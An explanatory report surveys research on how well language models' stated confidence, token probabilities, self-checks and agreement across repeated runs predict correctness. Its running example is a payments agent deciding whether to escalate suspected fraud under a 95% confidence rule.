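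The strongest recent models do much better with stated numbers. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability. For example, if a model gives a 0.30 probability that delivery notes are forged, and a probability of fraud of 0.95 if they are forged and 0.20 if they are genuine, the overall probability of fraud must be 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.425. Potash asked for each probability in a separate call, then compared the model's stated overall probability with the calculated one. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

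The other five models were less coherent, though not all in the same way. GLM 5.3's errors mostly changed direction when Potash reworded the question, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's errors persisted across wordings, and averaging can't fix those. A model that follows one probability rule may still break another. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never rated a joint claim as more likely than one of its parts, but it got the order wrong in 29% of tests where a probability should only rise or only fall as some factor increases.

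Coherent numbers can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were about four times as far from the true probabilities as from its own calculated ones, measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Potash kept the true probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, so the test is weak evidence about numbers near 0.95. The most useful finding for the company is that incoherence can serve as a warning. Within each model, the direct answers that disagreed most with the calculated ones had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those that nearly matched. A company could ask separately for the probabilities used in the calculation and send a payment to a person if the result disagrees with the model's direct answer.

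### Scores that hardly depend on the answer

The sums of about 6 suggest that a stated number may have little to do with the particular answer it accompanies. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested this directly on 11 models. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much more the confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the extra difference for stated confidence was 0.03 on science questions and 0.07 on questions about people, places and other entities, compared with 0.18 and 0.25 for P(True).

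Xia and colleagues show with a simulation that standard measures can miss this problem. Each question has a difficulty d, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and every answer to it is right with probability 1 − d. A signal that reports 1 − d regardless of the answer has almost no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.83, yet it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score. In the payments example, such a signal would separate files that are easy to judge from hard ones, but it would give "fraud" and "not fraud" the same score on each file.

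### Answer first, commit later

If a model's stated confidence only weakly tracks whether its answer is correct, it may be tracking something else. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that it largely reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer.

The experiment uses three calls to separate answering from committing. In the first, the model answers a question. In the second, it sees the question and its answer and states its confidence, either as a number from 0 to 100 or as one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Abstaining is not mentioned in either call. In the third, the model again sees the question and its answer, but not its stated confidence, and chooses whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The standard prompt for this call urges caution, and a neutral version leaves the warning out.

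Kumaran ran this on Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B, all answering without reasoning. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions converted to multiple choice with four options, and from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. Kumaran took the token probability of the option the model chose and corrected it with a temperature fitted on separate questions.

Across both sets, the corrected token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for stated labels and 0.50 to 0.68 for stated numbers. But the stated numbers were often good predictors of whether the model would abstain, as these SimpleQA results show.

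| Model | Stated number: correctness | Stated number: abstention | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.555 | 0.780 | 0.623 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.508 | 0.608 | 0.663 | 0.635 |
| GPT-4o | 0.606 | 0.842 | 0.742 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.629 | 0.879 | 0.734 | 0.673 |

Kumaran calls the difference between the two AUROCs the decision–truth gap:

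gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

The gap is 0.879 − 0.629 = 0.25 for Qwen3's stated number and −0.06 for its token probability. The contrast is less clear for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, whose token probabilities also had gaps of 0.14 and 0.10 on these questions.

The pattern held up well when Kumaran repeated the test with the neutral prompt and with four reasoning models, adding two harder sets of questions. Stated confidence had an average gap of 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, questions, prompt and format. Token probabilities had no reliable gap over the 23 combinations where they were available. Exceptions to the pattern included Gemma 4's stated numbers on MMLU-Pro, almost 99% of which were exactly 100 and so couldn't be used to predict anything.

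### Is abstention just a cutoff on confidence?

Such a gap doesn't prove that stated confidence reflects anything besides an estimate of correctness. The model might make an imperfect estimate of correctness and abstain whenever it falls below some cutoff. The estimate would then predict abstention perfectly but correctness imperfectly.

The ten payments from the first example show this. The signal had an AUROC of 0.78 for fraud. If the agent escalates every payment scored 0.95 or above, the same signal predicts its escalations with an AUROC of 1. The gap is 0.22, even though the agent based its decisions only on the fraud estimate.

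To test this explanation, Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything token probability could predict. Suppose two answers both have a token probability of 0.80, and answers at that level usually get a stated 85. If the model states 95 for one and 75 for the other, the residuals are +10 and −10. Kumaran reasoned that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residuals would be noise, predicting neither correctness nor abstention. If stated confidence also contained a readiness to commit, Kumaran expected the residuals to predict abstention but not correctness.

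The results matched the second prediction. The residuals for the stated labels predicted abstention in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Their median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, which is no better than chance. Conversely, removing stated confidence from token probability left residuals that predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

However, the analysis doesn't fully rule out the cutoff explanation. If the model abstains whenever a noisy estimate falls below a cutoff, noise that raises the estimate also makes the model more likely to commit. The noise would then predict abstention but not correctness, which is what Kumaran found. The residuals would predict neither abstention nor correctness only if the noise entered after the model had formed its estimate, when it wrote its number down.

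The analysis shows that stated confidence and the later decision share a component that has little to do with being right. This component can't be due to chance in a single sample, because these models ran at temperature 0 and never saw their stated confidence when they decided. The model produces it again from the question and its answer, whether we call it noise or readiness to commit.

Kumaran also applied a simple classifier to Gemma 4's internal activations just after its answer, before any mention of abstaining. It predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether the answer was correct with 0.66. We would expect some difference, because the decision depends only on the model and its prompt, while correctness also depends on the world. The directions in the activations that predicted the two outcomes were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of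 −0.01, which is more telling than the difference in AUROC.

In a further test, Kumaran took the direction in the model's activations associated with high stated confidence and removed the part it shared with token probability. Pushing the activations toward the low-confidence end of the remaining direction made the model abstain more often. This is evidence that the remaining component influences the decision to abstain, but Kumaran ran this test only on Gemma 4. An earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), found that stated confidence and token probability each helped predict abstention after accounting for the other.

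### The agent's number as a check on the agent

A company adds a 95% rule because it doesn't want to rely on the agent's readiness to escalate. If the agent's stated number mostly reflects that readiness, the company is still relying on it.

Suppose the agent is ready to escalate 60 of 100 suspicious payments, and 36 of the 60 are frauds. It states a confidence of at least 95% for 50 of them. If the stated number is unrelated to fraud among these 60, about 30 of the 50 will be frauds. A rule requiring 95% would block ten escalations, but about 40% of the rest would still be false accusations, the same share as before. The company could mistake the high numbers for independent evidence of fraud.

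Kumaran's data are close to this extreme. Once the model's decision was taken into account, correctness explained at most 5% of the variation in stated labels, while the decision explained 11% to 48%. The decisions were only a rough guide to correctness. With the cautious prompt, GPT-4o abstained on 85% of its wrong SimpleQA answers, but also on 65% of its right ones.

A model's readiness to commit doesn't account for how much each kind of error would hurt the company. The models that Wang and colleagues tested hardly responded to stated penalties, so a company can't assume that an agent's "95%" reflects a false accusation being 19 times as bad as a missed fraud. Yet changing the prompt can shift an agent's decisions a lot. Removing the warning from the prompt cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%.

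A corrected token probability is a better candidate for an independent check, at least for a model that answers without reasoning. The correction was large, though, with fitted temperatures between 3.4 and 7.8. At a temperature of 5, a yes/no answer needs a raw probability of about 0.9999996 to reach 0.95 after correction. An interface that rounds probabilities would show 1.00, so the software would have to use the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". The correction would also hold only for the prompt the company fitted it on.

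### An experiment on disputed claims

Neither study tested anything like a fraud accusation. Matta and colleagues' main results come from one model, which also judged which of its own answers meant the same thing. Kumaran's questions have accepted answers, and committing to an answer only meant that a fictitious user would see it. Withholding a trivia answer may have little in common with withholding an accusation. The models are also older than today's strongest ones, which Potash found to be fairly coherent.

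A better test would use factual claims that were disputed at first and settled later. Researchers could collect fraud allegations that courts or auditors decided after the models' training data ended, and give each model only the evidence available when the allegation was made. They would measure the four confidence signals in separate sessions and let the model decide whether to escalate in another session.

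The test would need to vary the evidence and the seriousness of a mistake independently. Only some versions of a file would include a delivery note that supports the supplier. Escalating would mean asking a colleague privately in some versions and reporting to the police in others. Every session would describe the consequence, including those where the model is asked only for its confidence.

The delivery note should affect both the stated probability of fraud and the decision to escalate, but the consequence should affect only the decision. If the stated number falls when only the consequence becomes more serious, it partly measures readiness to act. If it stays the same, and also separates true allegations from false ones among the cases the model escalates, Kumaran's interpretation would be wrong for this kind of claim. With 300 settled allegations, half of them true, researchers could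 measure an AUROC of about 0.65 to within 0.06 either way, which should be precise enough to detect a decision–truth gap of 0.16, the average in Kumaran's tests.

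## What reasoning before answering does to each signal

Much of the evidence so far comes from models that answer immediately. The strongest current models usually write a reasoning trace before answering, which changes what each confidence signal measures.

### One trace out of many

Suppose the payments agent reasons about the six invoices before it gives a verdict. The same file can produce many different traces. If r stands for one of them, the overall probability that the agent ends with "fraud" is

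P(fraud) = Σ_r P(r) × P(fraud given r).

P(r) is the probability of trace r, and the last factor is the probability of the word "fraud" given that trace. A token probability read at the end of a run measures only the last factor, for the one trace the agent happened to write.

The probability shown in one run can differ greatly from the average across reasoning traces. Suppose seven of ten equally likely traces end in "fraud" at 0.99, and the other three end in "no fraud" at 0.99, which leaves 0.01 for fraud. The model's overall probability of answering "fraud" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70, but each run shows a verdict with a probability of 0.99. A company that runs the agent once has a 70% chance of seeing "fraud, 0.99", with no sign that three runs in ten would have cleared the supplier.

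A single reading misses more when each trace settles the answer more firmly. If all ten traces had ended in "fraud" at 0.70, one reading would have given the correct average. When each reading is either 0.99 or 0.01, the company learns little more from one reading than from one vote.

Enough repeated runs recover the average. About 70% of them will end in "fraud", and averaging their final token probabilities gives nearly the same figure. But like any agreement score, this figure measures how often the model concludes "fraud", not the probability that the supplier committed it.

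### Why the last reading saturates

The token probability of the final answer is conditional on the reasoning trace. A value near 1 is appropriate if the reasoning has settled the question. For example, an agent that has correctly added up six invoices should be almost sure of the total. But if a trace ends with "so this is fraud", the verdict will almost certainly be "fraud", whether or not the reasoning is sound. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), this problem disrupted a planned comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence, because naming an option in the reasoning strongly biased the token probabilities of the model's final choice.

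The math tests by Ma and colleagues show how complete the saturation can be. The table gives model accuracy and the calibration error (ECE) of two signals on a set of school problems and a harder set.

| Model (8B) | Problems | Accuracy | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | school | 0.824 | 0.166 | 0.097 |
| Llama 3.1 | hard | 0.350 | 0.622 | 0.333 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | school | 0.650 | 0.304 | 0.315 |
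| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | hard | 0.320 | 0.637 | 0.634 |
| Qwen3, thinking | school | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3, thinking | hard | 0.810 | 0.190 | 0.183 |

For Qwen3, the calibration error of the answer tokens equals the share of wrong answers, 4.2% on one set and 19.0% on the other, as happens when a model gives practically every answer a probability of 1.00. A 95% threshold would have accepted the wrong answers along with the right ones.

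P(True) helped Llama a good deal but barely helped the two reasoning models. This may be because the prompt for the check includes the whole response, so the model judges the answer right after reading an argument for it. But P(True) didn't help a small Qwen3 model without built-in reasoning either, so that may not be the whole explanation.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of reasoning on tasks where false alarms must be rare. Models labelled texts as safe or unsafe, and answers as faithful or unfaithful to a source document. The paper used the token probability of the label as the confidence signal, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning made the labels more accurate overall. But with the cutoff set so that at most 1% of safe texts triggered an alarm, a version of Llama 3 8B trained for the task caught 40.0% of the unsafe texts without reasoning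 and only 13.8% with it.

With reasoning, most scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the label was wrong. Without reasoning, more scores were moderate, and wrong labels tended to have less extreme scores. The researchers also cut the reasoning traces off after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe" at that point. For one harmless text, it rose from 9% to 99% over the full trace. The average over all false alarms rose similarly.

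Neither setting would be good enough for the company. If 1% of payments were fraudulent and the same rates applied, 29% of escalated payments would be fraudulent without reasoning and 12% with it. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores from both settings kept the advantages of each, so a second call with reasoning off may be worth adding.

### Reading the probability partway through

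Token probabilities can be read earlier to avoid the saturated ending. For reasoning models, Kumaran read them at a checkpoint either within the trace or after it. They were a weak signal, which Kumaran attributes to the uncertainty being spread along the trace instead of concentrated in the answer token. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did in four of seven combinations of model and question set, though token probability did better for models that answered directly.

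An early reading gives the answer the model would produce if the software stopped it there, which may not match the average over all the ways the trace could continue. The reading also depends heavily on where the software cuts the trace. For the harmless text that went from 9% to 99%, a company could have obtained a low or a high score by choosing the position afterwards.

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, measured calibration at each step as a 7-billion-parameter model solved 300 school math problems in numbered steps. Zhao turned the average log-probability of each step's tokens into a confidence score. The ECE rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

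This is weak evidence that calibration gets worse as reasoning goes on. The reported rank correlation between step number and error is 0.27, which is not statistically significant, whereas the steady rise Zhao describes would give a correlation of 1. Only long solutions have an eighth step, and those probably belong to harder problems. The average score stayed nearly constant while accuracy varied, so the error could grow just because later steps come from harder problems. The score also covers all the words in a step, not just the answer.

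Zhao got a more useful signal by stopping the model after each reasoning step and sampling five answers. When the answers became more alike at every step, the final answer was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% otherwise. The total increase in agreement didn't predict correctness. But simply preferring shorter solutions did about as well as the new signal, with an area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) of 0.310 against 0.311.

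### Pooling the whole trace, and the problem of length

*On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that token probabilities pooled over the full trace give more reliable confidence signals than individual tokens. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, averages over the whole response had lower ECE than the answer tokens alone in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. As a response went on, the average token probability tended to rise if the final answer was right and fall if it was wrong, through small differences that added up.

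The improvement in calibration doesn't necessarily mean that the score can identify errors. Averaging over a trace lowers every score, because the trace contains many words that the model could easily have replaced with others, and lower scores improve the calibration of an overconfident model. For the distilled DeepSeek model, the trace average had an ECE of 0.253 on school problems and 0.588 on hard ones. If the model's scores were too high throughout, they averaged 0.90 on the school problems and 0.91 on the hard ones, although accuracy fell from 65% to 32%.

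An audit of one such score raises a further doubt. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, studied DeepConf, a method that scores traces to decide which ones to keep. At each position, DeepConf takes the 20 likeliest tokens and computes

c = −(1/20) × Σ ln p_j.

The value c is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other 19 probabilities are then tiny. DeepConf averages c over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and uses the lowest average as the trace's score.

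Mallappa had a small reasoning model attempt 500 math problems 16 times each. The AUROC in the table below is the chance that a right solution scores higher than a wrong one to the same problem.

| Score | Competition problems | School problems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest average, with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

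To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts the score from the logarithm of the trace's length. The part of the score that the line didn't explain was no better than chance.

Part of the reason is mathematical. Confidence drifts slowly up and down along a trace, so a longer trace gives it more time to reach a low point. When Mallappa extended the examined part of long traces on competition problems from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest average fell by 0.74. With the tokens shuffled, which removes the slow drift, it fell by only 0.15.

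The audit doesn't directly refute Ma and colleagues. It covers one 1.5-billion-parameter model, and only 31 competition problems and 96 school problems had both right and wrong solutions to compare. DeepConf's lowest average is also a different measure from an average over the whole trace. But Mallappa found that removing the effect of length likewise reduced the performance of mean confidence over the whole trace to about chance. Anyone who proposes a pooled score should therefore show that it does better than a token count.

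This matters for the payments agent because a file with 60 invoices needs a longer trace than a file with six. If a pooled score mostly measures trace length, it will indicate more doubt about the larger file even when the evidence in it is clear.

Ma and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps the trace fixed and randomly switches off parts of the network each time the model processes it. If the answer's probabilities vary a lot between passes, the method lowers the confidence. On the hard problems, this cut Qwen3's ECE from 0.190 to 0.028. The researchers had to choose a dropout rate for each model and problem set, and the method requires access to the model's weights. It still relies on only one trace.

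### When more reasoning improves a stated number

Stated confidence has an advantage here, because a model that writes its number after the trace can use the doubts and alternatives in it. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, measured how much this helps. They put 270 questions, mostly about facts and math, to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off or by adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue.

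With no reasoning, the stated numbers were barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80. Accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%, but that doesn't explain the whole increase in AUROC. On factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy stayed nearly the same.

Podolak and Verma then showed only the trace to another model and had it predict the answer. That model's uncertainty separated DeepSeek's right and wrong answers almost as well as DeepSeek's stated number did (AUROC 0.841 against 0.851). They conclude that the stated number summarizes the alternatives in the trace. If so, a single trace that covers several explanations of the six invoices gives some of the same information as repeated runs. They also conclude that DeepSeek has no direct access to its own uncertainty, but this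 doesn't follow, because the same doubts could be in both the text and the model's internal activations.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence in favor of reasoning. It compares six reasoning models with versions of the same models that had no reasoning training or had reasoning switched off, on six sets of questions. The models chose from ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure. On trivia, for example, GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029 and its non-reasoning counterpart 0.084, with nearly equal accuracy.

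Yoon and colleagues also stopped the models at each tenth of the trace and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration mostly improved as the trace went on, while the other models showed no consistent improvement. To find the cause, the researchers edited one model's traces. Removing the passages where it explored alternatives or changed direction raised its ECE on trivia from 0.042 to 0.161, while removing its explicit assessment of its confidence raised the ECE only to 0.063. So for a fraud verdict, having the agent consider innocent explanations probably helps more than having it assess its own confidence.

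These results don't solve the company's problem, though. The reasoning models still had ECEs of around 0.2 or more on a harder set of factual questions, and a 95% threshold falls inside the top confidence level, which covers 90% to 100%.

### When more reasoning raises overconfidence

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported less favorable results in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested four commercial reasoning models on five sets of questions, including graduate-level science, with low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. The models often stated more than 85% confidence even in wrong answers, and more reasoning made them more overconfident, particularly in those answers.

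The researchers then had the models read their earlier traces and look for flaws before stating a confidence. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Having an agent review its reasoning about the invoices might therefore make its stated confidence more or less accurate, depending on the model.

Two other papers report that longer reasoning causes overconfidence, but their evidence is less relevant to the fraud rule. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, gave an 8-billion-parameter model 47 trick questions. Its ECE fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning, which is the opposite of a drift toward overconfidence. The paper also reports average confidence more than 25 percentage points above accuracy at every level of reasoning. These results can't both be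 right, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, had models guess how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to statements in published reports. Longer reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimate the scientists' confidence, though this is a different task from judging its own answers. Access to a search engine raised accuracy from 45.0% to 88.3%, which the researchers take as a sign that information matters more than reasoning. But a search could have turned up the original reports, where the scientists' ratings appear next to the statements.

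Yoon's and Mei's teams disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Yoon's team mainly compared reasoning with little or none, while Mei's team compared a lot of reasoning with less. When Yoon's team forced their models to reason for longer by adding "Wait", calibration didn't reliably improve. Perhaps some reasoning helps by bringing up alternatives, and further reasoning mostly adds arguments for an answer the model has already chosen.

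The questions and models differed too. Yoon's clearest gains came on factual questions, where reasoning hardly changed accuracy, and the main comparison used only open models with about 32 billion parameters. Mei's team tested commercial models and found the worst calibration on questions that require expert knowledge. Judging a payment file is probably more like answering those questions.

Some measures can also make reasoning look harmful. Suppose a model gets ten questions wrong with little reasoning, five at a stated 60% and five at 95%, so its average confidence in wrong answers is 77.5%. If more reasoning corrects the five at 60%, the average rises to 95%, although the model didn't become more confident in any of the remaining wrong answers. Average confidence in wrong answers is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent should reason. The share of answers above the cutoff that are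 wrong is a better one.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can also state its confidence before it starts to reason, but that number estimates whether it can solve the problem, while a number stated afterwards estimates whether the answer it reached is right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give both.

Each number has its own training target. Suppose the model solves a problem in six of ten attempts. The number before reasoning should be 0.6 every time, because the model doesn't yet know which attempt it is making. The number after reasoning has a target of 1 for the six right answers and 0 for the four wrong ones. The reward for an attempt includes

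1 − (before − share of attempts right)² + 1 − (after − z)²,

where z is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus rewards for being right and for using the required format.

The two numbers are linked by the same sum as before:

P(right) = Σ_r P(r) × P(right given r).

If an agent's confidence is calibrated both before and after reasoning, the number before reasoning equals the average of the numbers after it over many traces. An agent that states 0.70 before reasoning and 0.99 after nearly every trace must be miscalibrated at one or both of those points. A company can run this check on its own files without knowing which payments were fraudulent.

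Finlay and colleagues trained two models on math problems and compared CALIBER with methods that train only one number. The table shows CALIBER's results for the number given after reasoning, while the other methods produce theirs either before or after reasoning.

| Questions | Model size | ECE, best single-number method | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 7B | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.806 |
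| Math | 30B | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| Graduate science | 7B | 0.127 | 0.093 | 0.585 |
| Graduate science | 30B | 0.090 | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| Trivia | 7B | 0.121 | 0.082 | 0.809 |
| Trivia | 30B | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| Hard factual questions | 7B | 0.464 | 0.296 | 0.669 |
| Hard factual questions | 30B | 0.374 | 0.399 | 0.673 |

CALIBER had the lower ECE in seven of the eight rows. In the second row the two methods have almost the same ECE, but the single-number method, which asks for confidence before reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.508, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on math was 1 to 2 points lower than after training for right answers alone. The math figures probably slightly overstate every method's performance, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which stage of training to report.

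Swapping the two targets raised ECE in all six comparisons on questions unlike the training problems. On math, it made calibration much worse for the larger model (an ECE of 0.087 against 0.022) but slightly better for the smaller one (0.024 against 0.028).

The reasoning trace changed the smaller model's stated confidence only modestly. On unfamiliar questions, confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when the answer was right and fell by an average of 3.6 when it was wrong. Much of the information in the final number may therefore come from the difficulty of the question, which the model can partly judge before it reasons.

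### Where a rule should take its reading

A 95% rule should specify when to measure confidence, as well as the question and the permitted answers. The company acts on the agent's verdict about a particular payment, so it should measure confidence after the agent has examined the evidence. A number stated before reasoning, like P(IK), can help the company decide whether to send a file straight to a person, but it isn't a probability of fraud.

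The token probability at the end of a single trace is a poor choice because it can be 0.99 for either verdict. On current evidence, the best candidate is an average over several complete traces, either the share that end in "fraud" or the mean stated probability of fraud. If the company can run only one trace, the number stated at the end is more promising than the token probability. The rule should also specify the amount of reasoning, because a cutoff that works at medium effort may fail at high effort.

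A trial on payments with known outcomes could settle the choice. The agent would review each payment 20 times, and the company would record:

- the probability of fraud stated at the end of each trace;
- the final token probability of "fraud", where the interface provides it;
- the token probability from a separate call with reasoning off;
- the length of the trace.

The company would use half of the payments to fit a correction for each signal and for the averages over 20 traces. On the other half, it would apply the 95% cutoff and add up the losses, counting 19 for a false escalation and 1 for a missed fraud. If the average over 20 traces gives a clearly lower total loss than a single stated number, the extra runs are worth paying for. If trace length alone does as well as a pooled score, the company should drop the pooled score. If no reading gives a lower total loss than never escalating,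 the agent shouldn't escalate on its own at any of these reading points.

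## How the signals hold up over long agent runs

Most of the tests so far had a model answer one question or judge one file. But the payments agent searches for the supplier's invoices, opens purchase orders, queries the delivery database, adds up amounts and takes notes before it gives a verdict. Researchers call this sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results a trajectory.

A trajectory can go wrong in ways that a single answer can't. Suppose the agent misspells the supplier's name when it searches the delivery database and gets no results. It records that "no delivery notes exist", and thirty steps later it counts their absence as evidence of fraud. Each later step may follow correctly from that record, so there is no sign of doubt near the verdict. A token probability measured there would probably be close to 1, as it is after a faulty reasoning trace.

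### Twenty steps at 98%

Suppose an investigation takes 20 steps, all of which must go right, and each has a 98% chance of doing so. Multiplying gives 0.98^20 = 0.67, but this is correct only if the errors are independent. If the errors never fall in the same run, 20 × 2% = 40% of runs contain one, and the reliability of a run is 0.60. If they all fall in the same 2% of runs, it is 0.98. In general, for n steps that each have reliability p, the reliability R of the whole run satisfies

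max(0, 1 − n(1 − p)) ≤ R ≤ p.

Even perfect calibration at every step doesn't narrow this range. Lin, Lan and colleagues show this with a fair coin in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). Suppose two steps both succeed if the coin lands heads and both fail otherwise. A confidence of 50% in each step is perfectly calibrated, and their product is 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

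The exact formula multiplies conditional probabilities:

R = (1 − λ_1) × (1 − λ_2) × … × (1 − λ_n),

where λ_t is the chance that step t fails when every earlier step has succeeded. Estimating λ_t for late steps is difficult because few long runs are still free of errors by then.

For a 20-step run to be 95% reliable, each step must be 99.74% reliable if errors are independent, and 99.75% reliable in the worst case. A confidence signal rounded to two decimals would show 1.00 for both, and also for a step that is only 99.5% reliable.

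Lin and colleagues measured how errors cluster in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. They used a planning program to compute the distance to the goal after every action, and counted a step as correct if it didn't increase that distance. For the open model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average step reliabilities predicted that 49% of runs would reach step 20 without a wrong step, but 62% did. At step 50, the prediction was 14%, but the actual share was 27%. Multiplication underestimated the share of error-free runs because the errors were concentrated in some runs.

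Multiplying the model's stated confidence numbers can err in the other direction, because overconfidence compounds. If a model states 80% at each of four steps but is right only 60% of the time, the product is 0.41, more than three times the correct value of 0.13. In a test with chains of four math or trivia questions, calibration error (ECE) was 0.16–0.20 on single questions and 0.36–0.53 on whole chains.

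This arithmetic assumes that one wrong step ruins the run. An agent that notices the misspelled name and repeats the search may still reach the right verdict despite the failed step. The company therefore needs a signal about the whole run, which it can't get by multiplying the confidence in each step.

### All the signals on the same runs

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Five models, including gpt-4o-mini and the open model MiniMax-M3, each carried out 478 tasks. Of these, 200 were multi-turn tool-calling tasks from the BFCL-v4 benchmark, and 278 came from τ²-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a telecom company or a shop. Each model did every task once at temperature 0 and then three more times at temperature 0.7. The paper tested how well each signal predicted whether the first run had succeeded.

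A token probability covers one turn, so scoring a whole run requires a rule for combining the turns. If an agent takes five turns with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.70, 0.99 and 0.99, the first and last turns both give 0.99, the average gives 0.93 and the minimum gives 0.70. In the experiment, the choice of rule could reverse the result. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, the average over turns had an AUROC of 0.73, while the first turn had an AUROC of 0.23, so it mostly ranked failed runs above successful ones.

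P(True) avoids the pooling problem because the model judges the whole transcript, up to its last action, in one extra call. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models. In the token column, each action's score is the product of its token probabilities, and these scores are pooled in each of the four ways.

| Tasks | Token probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 0.39–0.69 | 0.75–0.85 |
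| Airline | 0.30–0.62 | 0.23–0.66 |
| Telecom | 0.23–0.73 | 0.61–0.85 |
| Shop | 0.32–0.64 | 0.59–0.71 |

Measuring agreement between runs requires defining a match, since two good runs may use different tools in a different order. One version compares the sets of action types in each run. Another uses a separate model as a judge, which reads both transcripts and decides whether they reached the same outcome. On the tool-calling tasks, agreement scored 0.71 to 0.77 for four of the five models. On the airline tasks, the version with a judge scored 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B, the highest value for any agreement measure. But it scored only 0.34 for gpt-4o-mini on the telecom tasks, where that model succeeded just 11% of the time and the judge was therefore mostly comparing failed runs.

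The next table averages each family's results over all combinations of model and task set.

| Signal | Extra work per task | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | none | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| P(True) or stated confidence | one call | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Agreement in actions | three runs | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Agreement in the final message | three runs | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Agreement in outcome, judged by a model | three runs, three short calls | 0.69 | 0.87 |

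These averages use the best variant for each model and task set, chosen after the results were known, which favors families with many variants. Token probabilities did poorly even with twelve variants, while the judged outcome had only one. Bouchard and Chauhan conclude that self-assessment is the strongest signal that takes little compute, that agreement is often the best overall, and that no signal is reliable everywhere.

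The samples are too small to rank the two leading families. The airline set has only 50 tasks, and one model succeeded on just ten of them. The 95% intervals for AUROC are typically about ±0.10, and about ±0.17 in the smallest samples. Agreement beat self-assessment on the airline tasks for all five models, but the difference was statistically clear for only one.

Ranking runs well also isn't enough for a 95% rule. The calibration error of the self-assessments ranged from 0.05 to 0.56, depending on the model and the tasks. Even when three reruns all agree, that shows only that the true agreement rate is probably above 0.37 (the value of r at which r³ = 0.05). Three reruns can help decide which runs a person should check first, but they can't show that a verdict is stable 95% of the time.

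### Forecasts before the work and reviews after it

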